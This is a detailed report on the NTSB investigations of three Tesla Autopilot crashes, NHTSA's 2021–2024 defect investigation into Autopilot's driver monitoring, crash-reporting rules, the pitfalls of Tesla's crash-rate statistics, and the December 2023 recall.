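| What the car hit | Parked fire truck | Highway barrier | Side of a crossing semitrailer |
| Impact speed | 31 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Time without hands detected before impact | 3 minutes 41 seconds | About 6 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Hands-off alerts in the last stretch on Autopilot | Four visual, one audible | Two visual, one audible | None |
| Collision warning | 0.49 seconds before impact | None | None |
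| Automatic emergency braking | None | None | None |
| Driver | Unhurt | Died | Died |

### Culver City: a fire truck behind the car ahead

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle ahead moved right to go around the fire truck. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the Tesla then detected no vehicle ahead and accelerated toward 80 mph, the speed its driver had set about five minutes earlier.

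This is known as a cut-out scenario, and it is hard for driver assistance systems because the stopped vehicle comes into view late. Several cars from other makers did badly in preliminary European tests of it. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle revealed in this way, especially above 50 mph, but the Culver City car was going less than half that speed. Emergency braking still required the radar and the camera to identify the same target, and investigators could not tell why they had not done so because there was no camera data.

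The car was moving slowly enough that the driver had a good chance of stopping in time. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 115 feet from the fire truck when it began to accelerate, three seconds before impact. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have stopped about 30 feet short of the truck.

The driver said he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought the driver was looking down at a phone or similar device in his left hand. Phone records rule out a call or text in the last minutes before the crash, but would not show whether he was using an app.

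Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. He said he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee, which the torque sensor could have missed. Autopilot did not detect his hands during the final 3 minutes 41 seconds. When following another vehicle at more than 45 mph, it would have alerted him after three minutes, but traffic had slowed to between 8 and 25 mph, where the limit was ten minutes. The system therefore allowed the longest periods without detected hands in slow, dense traffic, where vehicles often stop.

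The NTSB's finding of probable cause had three parts: the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system; Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving; and his use of Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. In the Williston crash, the board had listed the design only as a contributing factor.

Tesla said in a statement reported by Fortune (2019) that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings and that its quarterly data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without assistance. That comparison needs to account for where people use Autopilot, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. It also doesn't address the board's finding about whether the alerts kept this driver watching the road.

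### Mountain View: how Autopilot left its lane

In Culver City, Autopilot failed to react to something in the car's lane. In Mountain View, on March 23, 2018, it steered another car out of its lane and toward a concrete barrier.

The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was taking his Model X to work on US-101. He was in the second lane from the left, just before a left-hand exit. Between his lane and the exit lane lay a gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not supposed to enter. It was 630 feet long and ended at the barrier, behind a crash attenuator, a steel cushion that collapses to absorb an impact. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives this sequence:

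- 9.9 seconds before impact: The Tesla is going 66 mph, about 84 feet behind another car. The driver has set a speed of 75 mph.
- 5.9 seconds, 560 feet from the attenuator: Autosteer turns the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, toward the gore. The car detects no hands on the wheel from here on.
- 3.9 seconds, 375 feet: The Tesla is inside the gore. It no longer detects the car ahead, which has stayed in its lane, and starts to accelerate from 62 mph.
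- Impact: It hits the attenuator at 71 mph.

Autosteer centers the car by detecting the lane markings with a camera and predicting where the lane goes. The line between the driver's lane and the gore was worn and faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost its prediction of the lane briefly, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. If so, Autopilot followed the gore as though it were the lane. The low sun was also shining toward the camera from slightly left of center, but NTSB could not determine how much that mattered. NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the vision software but did not establish the exact cause.

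The cruise control then made things worse by accelerating, as it had in Culver City. It slowed the car only for vehicles it detected and otherwise returned to the set speed, so it sped up once the car ahead was out of its path. In both crashes, the software detected nothing in the lane and treated it as empty.

The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed them to recognize slow, stopped and braking vehicles, not attenuators. NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicle-shaped targets and went no higher than 45 mph. Autopilot also did not warn the driver when it lost track of the lane. His only warning was what he could see through the windshield, including traffic cones and a fallen plastic barricade in front of the attenuator.

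### What the driver knew about that spot

His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered left toward the same gore many times. On March 19, four days before his death, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

The car's records support this, although they contain no location data. NTSB used the times of his commute to identify two similar events, on February 27 and March 19. Each time, Autosteer steered left at what appeared to be the gore, and the driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. NTSB looked only at 15 days of morning commutes, so there may have been other events. On the day of the crash, a correction within two seconds would have come with about 375 feet still to go.

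He had also taken the car to a Tesla service center on March 6. The complaint in the service records was about a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control from working, and the staff could not reproduce it. The published evidence does not show that he told Tesla about the steering. After the car left the service center on March 12, Tesla tried 13 times to send it a software update meant partly to improve its recognition of faded lane markings, but the wireless connection was too poor each time. The NTSB did not know whether the update would have prevented the crash.

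This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers become complacent because failures are rare. He knew that Autopilot failed at this place and had caught it there earlier the same week. He may have come to rely on catching it, or he may have lost track of where he was, and the board's term "overreliance" covers both possibilities.

### The evidence that he was playing a game

The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had most likely distracted him. Diagnostic logs from his work iPhone showed that a multiplayer strategy game was active during the trip and in the foreground at the time of the crash. In the last 11.5 minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, which is close to typical for online play, compared with less than one kilobyte a minute overnight. Earlier logs showed the game active during his drive to work on each of the four previous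 mornings.

The logs cannot show whether he was holding the phone. His wife said he loved such games but never played them while driving, and an app can stay open when nobody is using it. But given the data use, the daily pattern and nearly six seconds without any reaction, the board's "most likely" seems about right.

If the driver was playing a game, the steering-wheel check was even weaker than the earlier crashes had suggested, because by its measure he was fairly engaged. Autopilot detected torque on the wheel for about two thirds of the time it was on, far more than at Williston or Culver City. He received no alert in the last 15 minutes, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

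The NTSB listed Autopilot's steering into the gore area first in its probable cause, then the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The board also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator, a barrier that cushions impacts, had been working. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, the highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state had not yet replaced it. The driver in that earlier crash had hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph and survived.

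The board also asked nine phone makers to disable distracting functions by default whenever a vehicle is moving. Apple already had an optional feature that silenced calls and messages, but only about one in five iPhone owners in a survey had set it to turn on automatically when they drove. Apple told investigators it had no policy on employees' phone use while driving, and the board recommended that it adopt one.

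### Delray Beach: the Williston crash again

On March 1, 2019, shortly before dawn, a 50-year-old man was driving his Model 3 to work on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck came out of a farm driveway on his right, slowed but did not stop at the stop sign, and began to cross in front of him. The Tesla passed under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof, as in the Williston crash nearly three years earlier.

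NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the driver last turned on Autopilot seconds before the crash. He switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact, at 69 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car last detected his hands on the wheel 7.7 seconds before impact, little more than two seconds after he turned on Autosteer.

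The car gave no hands-off alert because Tesla's software allowed about 25 seconds with hands off the wheel at that speed. Tesla had already shortened the alert timing to this in June 2018, after the Mountain View crash. The collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic, and the camera did not consistently track the truck. The same 2018 update added a feature to warn and brake for some unidentified objects. The car presumably had this feature, since it had the new alert timing, but Autopilot did not slow for the truck.

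Investigators found no sign that the driver was on a call or texting, and his wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. NTSB attributed his inattention to overreliance, which it inferred from his lack of reaction and the 7.7 seconds without wheel torque. The lack of torque is weak evidence, because a light touch may not register. The lack of any reaction is stronger evidence. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, before the truck started to cross. At 69 mph, the Tesla was then at most about 400 feet away when the truck started to cross. A driver who took a second and a half to react would have needed about 350 feet to stop, leaving little margin. But slowing down might have been enough, because at 11 mph the rest of the trailer needed less than two seconds to clear his path.

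The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention. It also named three contributing factors: Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit the system's use to suitable conditions, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits.

### Should the software block its own use?

It was arguable whether the Williston road lay within Autopilot's operational design domain, but the Delray Beach road was plainly outside it. By then Tesla's description limited Autosteer to roads without cross traffic, and the five miles of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. But Autopilot would still switch on wherever it could detect lane markings.

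Tesla told the board that these limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads, as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over. This position has some logic, because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for everything the system cannot handle, including a truck that fails to yield, and can judge conditions that a map does not show, such as fresh snow or roadworks.

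NTSB replied that drivers cannot be relied on to stay attentive, and that Level 2 cars could already identify the type of road they were on. It called Autopilot "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system". It also disagreed with Tesla about the SAE standard, which it interpreted as giving Level 2 systems a limited domain.

The board has the stronger argument. Tesla's position depends on drivers paying attention, which they failed to do in every one of these crashes, and it fits poorly with the company's own instructions. But limiting Autopilot by road type would have changed nothing in Culver City or Mountain View. Tesla considered Interstate 405, where the Culver City crash happened, suitable for Autopilot, and US-101, where the Mountain View crash happened, was also a freeway. At Delray Beach, a limit would have left the driver steering for himself. He would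 probably have watched the road more closely, but the truck would still have pulled out in front of him.

### How the manufacturers answered

After Williston, NTSB had asked six manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions (H-17-41) and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged (H-17-42). Five described the steps they were taking or planning, and the board rated their answers to both recommendations "Open—Acceptable Response". The board uses that rating when a recipient has made progress or has a plan but has not completed the work.

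Tesla never formally replied to the NTSB's two recommendations, but it gave investigators details of its new alert timing. The time a driver could go without hands on the wheel before an alert ranged from 60 seconds at 25 mph down to 10 seconds at 90 mph. In February 2020, the NTSB changed Tesla's rating on both recommendations from awaiting a response to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

The new timing was an improvement on three minutes, but it could not have helped much in these crashes. At 90 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in the ten seconds before an alert, and in all four Autopilot crashes the board had studied, the critical events took less than ten seconds. Tesla told investigators that its cars in Europe met the 15-second limit there, so it could have shortened the intervals at lower speeds in the United States too. A 15-second limit would still have been too long for Mountain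 View or Delray Beach, where the drivers' hands had been off the wheel for less than eight seconds. The main reason to monitor the driver's eyes or head instead is that a camera can detect a long look away within a few seconds.

Relations between the board and Tesla were poor. Tesla was a party to the Mountain View investigation, a status that lets a manufacturer supply technical staff. NTSB removed the company in April 2018 for breaking the terms. When investigators later asked for studies of how drivers behaved on Autopilot, Tesla's lawyer replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". The company still continued to answer technical questions.

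### The board's case against NHTSA

After Williston, the board had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems operate only in the conditions they are designed for (H-17-38). NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop one and would use its defect authority if it found a safety-related trend or a system that did not perform as designed. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, preferred voluntary guidance to rules that "could stifle innovation".

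The NTSB called NHTSA's approach "misguided, because it essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur". The board argued that if NHTSA was going to rely on defect investigations, they had to look ahead to foreseeable misuse, which the investigation it closed in 2017 had not done. That investigation described the steering-wheel check but did not test whether it kept drivers engaged, or measure how often owners misused Autopilot or drove with it on unsuitable roads. Tesla's stored driving data could have helped NHTSA do both.

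This criticism is strong because it rests on NHTSA's own policy. The agency's 2016 enforcement guidance said a system that fails to allow for a distracted driver "may also be an unreasonable risk to safety". NHTSA therefore did not need a new standard to examine whether Autopilot was such a system.

The board's claim that the Delray Beach crash might have been prevented if NHTSA had acted on recommendation H-17-38 was less convincing. The board had asked only for a way to verify safeguards. Tesla openly said that it did not think the limits applied, so a check would have revealed nothing new. To make Tesla change the software, NHTSA would have needed a binding standard or a defect case.

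Three of the board's recommendations after Mountain View dealt with this gap. In H-20-2, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk, and to enforce a remedy if it found a defect. In H-20-3, it asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, and in H-20-4, to then make those standards compulsory in new Level 2 cars. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which discusses the board's findings, called for minimum requirements for the whole interface between driver and system, not just driver monitoring. All five board members joined a statement by Jennifer Homendy that NHTSA was ignoring the Level 2 systems already on the road while it concentrated on higher levels of automation.

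NHTSA (2020) formally responded to the Mountain View recommendations in June 2020. Fourteen months later, it opened the preliminary evaluation of Autopilot that became its second defect investigation.

### Where the recommendations stand

In its list as of August 2026, NTSB gives no closing date for H-17-41 or H-17-42, but gives September 15, 2024, for H-17-43, a companion to H-17-41. NTSB also states in the list that there are still no performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring, which H-20-3 and H-20-4 were meant to bring about, and that carmakers still do not have to record how these systems operate.

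The NTSB has since investigated crashes involving other manufacturers' systems. *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars in partial automation mode hit stopped vehicles. In the Philadelphia crash, which also involved alcohol, the board found limitations in driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system. Ford was not among the six companies that received the 2017 recommendations.

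## The federal defect investigation of Autopilot, 2021 to 2024

On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened PE21-020, its second defect investigation of Autopilot. The agency had identified eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla came upon the scene of an earlier incident and hit one or more of the vehicles there. The Culver City crash was the earliest. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every case, the driver had been using either Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the part of Autopilot that controls speed.

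The investigation covered about 765,000 cars. NHTSA planned to examine how well Autopilot responded to hazards, where drivers could use it, and how the cars monitored drivers and enforced their attention. In its first Autopilot investigation, the agency had accepted Tesla's steering-wheel checks without measuring whether they kept drivers watching the road.

This time NHTSA (2021) asked for detailed data. In a letter of August 31, it asked Tesla when each car had last warned its driver before the crash, and when Autopilot had switched on or off in the final 30 seconds. It also asked why drivers could use Autopilot on roads Tesla did not intend it for, and how many miles each car had driven with it on. NHTSA also asked twelve other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems.

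### The crash-reporting order

About six weeks before opening the case, NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving a Level 2 system or an ADS. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few sources of timely crash reports, and these varied by manufacturer.

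Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off just before impact, as it often did.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The table compares the original terms, as described in Green Car Congress's *NHTSA orders crash reporting for vehicles equipped with Level 2 ADAS* (2021), with the terms in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

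| | June 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes that companies must report | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user involved | The same, except that a tow-away alone no longer counts |
| Deadline | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days, with updates only if there is new information |
| Less serious crashes | Monthly, for an ADS only, after any injury or property damage | Monthly, for an ADS only, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

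A 2023 amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. Under the current order, a company that fails to report fully or on time can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

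Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his transition team recommended repealing the crash-reporting order as "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which cited Reuters. Sources close to Tesla's executives told Reuters that the company "despises" the requirement and believes the data could mislead consumers.

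NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticized the decision to stop collecting reports of Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying consequence was a tow-away. In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA refused a request to drop Level 2 systems altogether, because reports about them had informed numerous investigations. It expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a regulation.

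### Hands on the wheel, but no response

On June 8, 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it was studying sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways, where Tesla recommended using Autosteer. Where video was available, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact, long enough for a car to travel about 760 feet at 65 mph.

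The agency had more detailed data for eleven of the crashes. In all eleven, the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel leading up to the impact, and none of the drivers took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no driver-engagement alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none during the final stretch on Autopilot.

Drivers could meet Autopilot's monitoring requirement by keeping a hand on the wheel, wherever they were looking. NHTSA concluded that drivers "may be compliant with the driver engagement strategy as designed". If so, the monitor was working as Tesla intended in crashes where nobody was effectively supervising the car.

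The data do not show where the drivers were looking. Some may have been reading a phone, while others may have seen the flashing lights and expected the car to slow down, as it usually did for traffic ahead. Torque on the wheel cannot distinguish between these drivers, and a camera would catch only those reading a phone.

NHTSA's figures on alerts are not entirely consistent. If nine cars gave no alert before the last minute and four of them never gave one, the other five must have given one in the last minute. But elsewhere in the same document, the agency wrote that only two drivers received an alert within five minutes of the crash. NHTSA also does not identify the eleven crashes. The Culver City crash was among the sixteen but probably not among the eleven, because the car had not detected its driver's hands for more than three minutes. None of this changes the finding that several drivers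 met the monitor's requirements and still drove into a visible emergency scene.

NHTSA also reviewed 191 crashes of other kinds and set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as other vehicles' actions, or because it lacked enough information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who did not intervene when needed, or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads other than limited-access highways.

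Detailed logs were available for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those 43 the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This is weaker evidence than the finding about the eleven crashes, because a driver who looks up in alarm may grab the wheel at that moment.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, more than four months after Tesla filed a recall. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two rounds of review. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators relied on camera video, event data recorders, logs and other records. For the other 510, which Tesla reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions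 and had video and logs for only some.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated to the case | 81 | 7 |
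| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD, was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA treated the first three groups, 467 crashes in all, as relevant to the defect. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. The agency reports 49 injuries in these crashes, but its table shows that all 49 came from the 143 frontal crashes in the first round, so the total is probably higher.

NHTSA set aside slightly more than half of the crashes, including 16 of the 29 fatal ones. The remaining cases are more convincing because the agency did not blame Autopilot for every crash in which a driver or a news report had mentioned it. The second-round cases are less certain because investigators often had only the manufacturer's account.

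### Time to see the hazard

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first round, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, which is usually enough time to stop. Someone driving at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g needs about 360 feet to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds at its original speed. Some of the drivers who had between two and five seconds could therefore have stopped for a stationary object, while others could only have slowed down.

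NHTSA argued that an attentive driver with less than two seconds might still have made the crash less severe. The benefit would have been limited at highway speed, since even with a full two seconds, the driver in this example would still hit the object at about 60 mph.

In its closing summary, NHTSA said that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or mitigate the collision in all 211 frontal crashes, but it had measured that time for only about half of them.

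The agency also had data on how drivers responded in 135 crashes. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered less than a second before impact or not at all in 78 percent.

NHTSA does not report how many drivers had plenty of time and still failed to brake. If its figures on time available and on braking both come from the 143 frontal crashes in the first round, at least 27 of the 59 drivers who had five seconds or more braked in the last second or not at all. The true number is probably higher, because it would be as low as 27 only if nearly all the drivers who braked earlier were among the 59.

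In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, in a fatal crash that closely resembled the one at Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. The agency judged from public information that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

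### When only the steering switched off

Autosteer and the cruise control usually work together, but a driver could switch off the steering and leave the cruise control on without realizing it. Investigators found that this had apparently happened in 55 of the first-round crashes. These crashes developed as follows:

1. The driver put force on the steering wheel, either enough at once to pass the limit for manual override or in smaller movements that changed the car's direction.
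2. Autosteer switched off, but the cruise control kept the car at speed.
3. The driver did not take over the steering.
4. The car drifted out of its lane and, in most cases, off the road.

Of the 55 crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Even a slight turn can take a car out of its lane in that time. At 70 mph, a car angled one degree away from its lane moves sideways 1.8 feet per second, so it crosses a line three feet away in less than two seconds.

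Autopilot's design made it easier for drivers to turn off Autosteer without realizing it. Drivers had to apply some force to the wheel to avoid an alert, but too much force turned Autosteer off. NHTSA does not say how many overrides happened because drivers were trying to avoid an alert. The car also held its speed after Autosteer switched off, so drivers did not feel it slow down. A driver watching the road would probably still have noticed the drift. NHTSA named driver inattention, together with Autopilot's design, as the key factor.

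The crashes on slippery roads are weaker evidence about whether drivers were paying attention, because the car usually left its lane almost immediately after losing traction, when even an attentive driver might have had little chance to recover. These crashes raise the question of whether Tesla should have let people use Autopilot in conditions for which the company did not recommend it.

Both kinds of crash caused few injuries. The agency counted four injuries in 108 such crashes from the first round. Tesla now has to report such a crash only if it meets certain criteria, such as an airbag deploying or someone going to a hospital. It no longer has to report a crash just because a damaged car was towed.

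### When misuse becomes part of a defect

Tesla had told the NTSB that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where it is safe to use the system. NHTSA agreed that drivers must supervise, but did not accept that a driver's failure to do so cleared the manufacturer. It had already warned when it issued the reporting order in 2021 that misuse, including overreliance, "may create a foreseeable risk and potential safety defect", as quoted in SlashGear's *NHTSA Reveals Crash Clampdown On Autonomous And Driver-Assist Cars*.

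In 2022, NHTSA reasoned that because a Level 2 system depends on its driver, designing it safely includes helping the driver supervise it. In 2024, the agency applied this reasoning to Autopilot, which was easy to switch on and took a large share of control over the car. This encouraged drivers to trust the system, but its checks on their attention were weak. NHTSA found that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected from Autopilot and what it could do, which in its view led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

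NHTSA held that safeguards have to suit the particular system, so a car that gives drivers more reason to look away needs stronger checks on whether they do. Otherwise, the agency's reasoning could make every Level 2 system defective, because some people will misuse any of them. The principle is sensible, but NHTSA did not set a limit on how long a driver may look away or how many inattentive drivers a monitor must catch. Without such limits, a manufacturer cannot easily tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

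The crash data support a stronger case against Tesla than a general complaint about careless drivers. According to NHTSA, drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's engagement requirements, and the same lack of driver response occurred across all versions of Tesla's hardware.

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. Tesla wrote in its recall filing that December that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The agency said its own analysis aligned with that conclusion. Because Tesla acted without a formal order, NHTSA did not have to defend its theory of the defect in court.

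### How Autopilot differed from other systems

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems, which helped it argue that Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently. Its staff reviewed the companies' answers to its questions and tested some of their cars. They looked at how much control each system took, where it worked, how easily drivers could turn it on and how it monitored them. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive capabilities.

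Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, and enough force turned Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Automatic resumption might also have prevented some of the override crashes, because the car would have started steering again on its own.

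NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other companies generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team" in their product names. In 2017 the agency had considered the name outside the scope of its investigation. Its objection is reasonable, but it presented no measurements of how the name affected drivers.

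NHTSA's published comparison also omits the names and test results of the other companies' systems, so readers cannot check how far Tesla was from the rest of the industry. The steering finding is the easiest to verify, because anyone with access to the cars could repeat the test.

### What the crash files can prove

NHTSA studied only crashes, which limits what its figures on braking and steering can prove. A driver who sees a stopped truck and brakes in time usually does not appear in the data, so drivers who responded late will make up a large share of any set of frontal crashes, even among cars without automation. To show that 82 percent was unusually high, the agency would have needed the same figure for similar crashes in ordinary driving, which it did not provide.

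This problem does not undermine the finding about the steering-wheel monitor, because the crashes show that drivers could satisfy the car's checks without effectively supervising it. The crashes do not show how often this happened on trips that ended safely.

NHTSA did not publish a crash rate for Autopilot, although it had asked Tesla for the relevant mileage in 2021. In 2024 it explained that gaps in Tesla's data made the rate uncertain. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has a cellular connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla mostly received data for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a hood that lifts to protect pedestrians. Airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes reported to police in 2021. NHTSA found some crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no data from the car.

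Tesla still knew about more of its crashes than many competitors did. Most of the others relied mainly on customers to report crashes, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported to the agency, according to Reuters figures cited by Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla's numbers could be disproportionate because it collected more crash data in real time and had more cars with driver-assistance systems on the road.

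NHTSA recognized this problem and examined individual crashes instead of simply comparing crash counts. It looked at how long the hazard was visible, what the driver did and whether the crash was avoidable. This was a reasonable way to look for a defect. The agency showed that Autopilot's safeguards were weaker than those of other systems, but it did not show that Teslas crashed more often.

### What Tesla's crash rates measure

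Tesla has answered criticism of Autopilot with its own crash statistics, as it did after the NTSB's Culver City report. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically publishes these statistics as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or another pyrotechnic device went off.

If Tesla counts crashes and miles the same way each time, such a rate can show whether these more serious crashes are becoming less common among its own cars. It is much less useful for deciding whether Autopilot makes driving safer.

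Comparing Tesla's crash rate with a national figure for all police-reported crashes would be especially misleading. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so counting only those would make a group of cars seem about five and a half times safer than counting them all. The exact distortion for Tesla would be different because its count also includes crashes that trigger devices other than airbags.

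Even a comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off can mislead if people use it on safer roads. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that drivers have one serious crash every two million miles on highways and one every 500,000 miles on city streets. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, compared with 40 percent of other miles, the totals will look like this:

| | Share of miles on highways | Miles per crash |
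|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 90% | 1.5 million |
| Autopilot off | 40% | 0.7 million |

In this example, Autopilot appears to be more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road. A poor comparison could also hide a real benefit. A fair one would need to account for the type of road, the weather, the driver and the age of the car.

The result also depends on when a crash counts as an Autopilot crash. In the override crashes, Autosteer had already switched off, and up to 12 of the 55 drivers crashed at least five seconds later. Counting these crashes as manual driving would make Autopilot look better and driving without it look worse.

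A favorable crash rate would not rule out a defect. Autopilot might prevent some crashes by keeping cars in their lanes while also making drivers more likely to miss a parked fire truck. If it prevented more crashes than it caused, the cars would be safer overall, but better driver monitoring could still prevent some of the remaining crashes.

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement to the reporting order, which it described as an early-warning system rather than a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said it could still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

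## The December 2023 recall and the evidence on driver monitoring

NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation led to a recall of 2,031,220 Teslas, which Tesla carried out with a software update. The company accepted that Autopilot's checks on drivers might be too weak, but it did not accept the agency's analysis. Four and a half months after the recall, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had fixed the problem. By then, two fatal crashes had exposed weaknesses in a different kind of check, used by Ford, in which a camera follows the driver's eyes.

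### What Tesla conceded

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) includes the required description of the defect, which states that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. These controls are the alerts, checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver engaged. Tesla estimated that every recalled car had the defect. Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, repeats the description almost word for word.

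The filing lists three ways misuse could raise the risk of a collision. The driver might be unprepared to intervene, unaware that Autosteer was off, or unaware that it was operating in conditions that limited it. These closely match the frontal collisions, accidental steering overrides and losses of traction that NHTSA had found in its crash files.

Tesla agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA had discussed its tentative conclusions with the company in several meetings between October 16 and December 4, 2023, and had said it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla decided on one on December 5. In the filing, Tesla maintained that the driver operates the vehicle whenever Autosteer is on and must keep hands on the wheel at all times. It listed nine warranty claims that might be related to the defect, whereas NHTSA had treated 467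 crashes as relevant.

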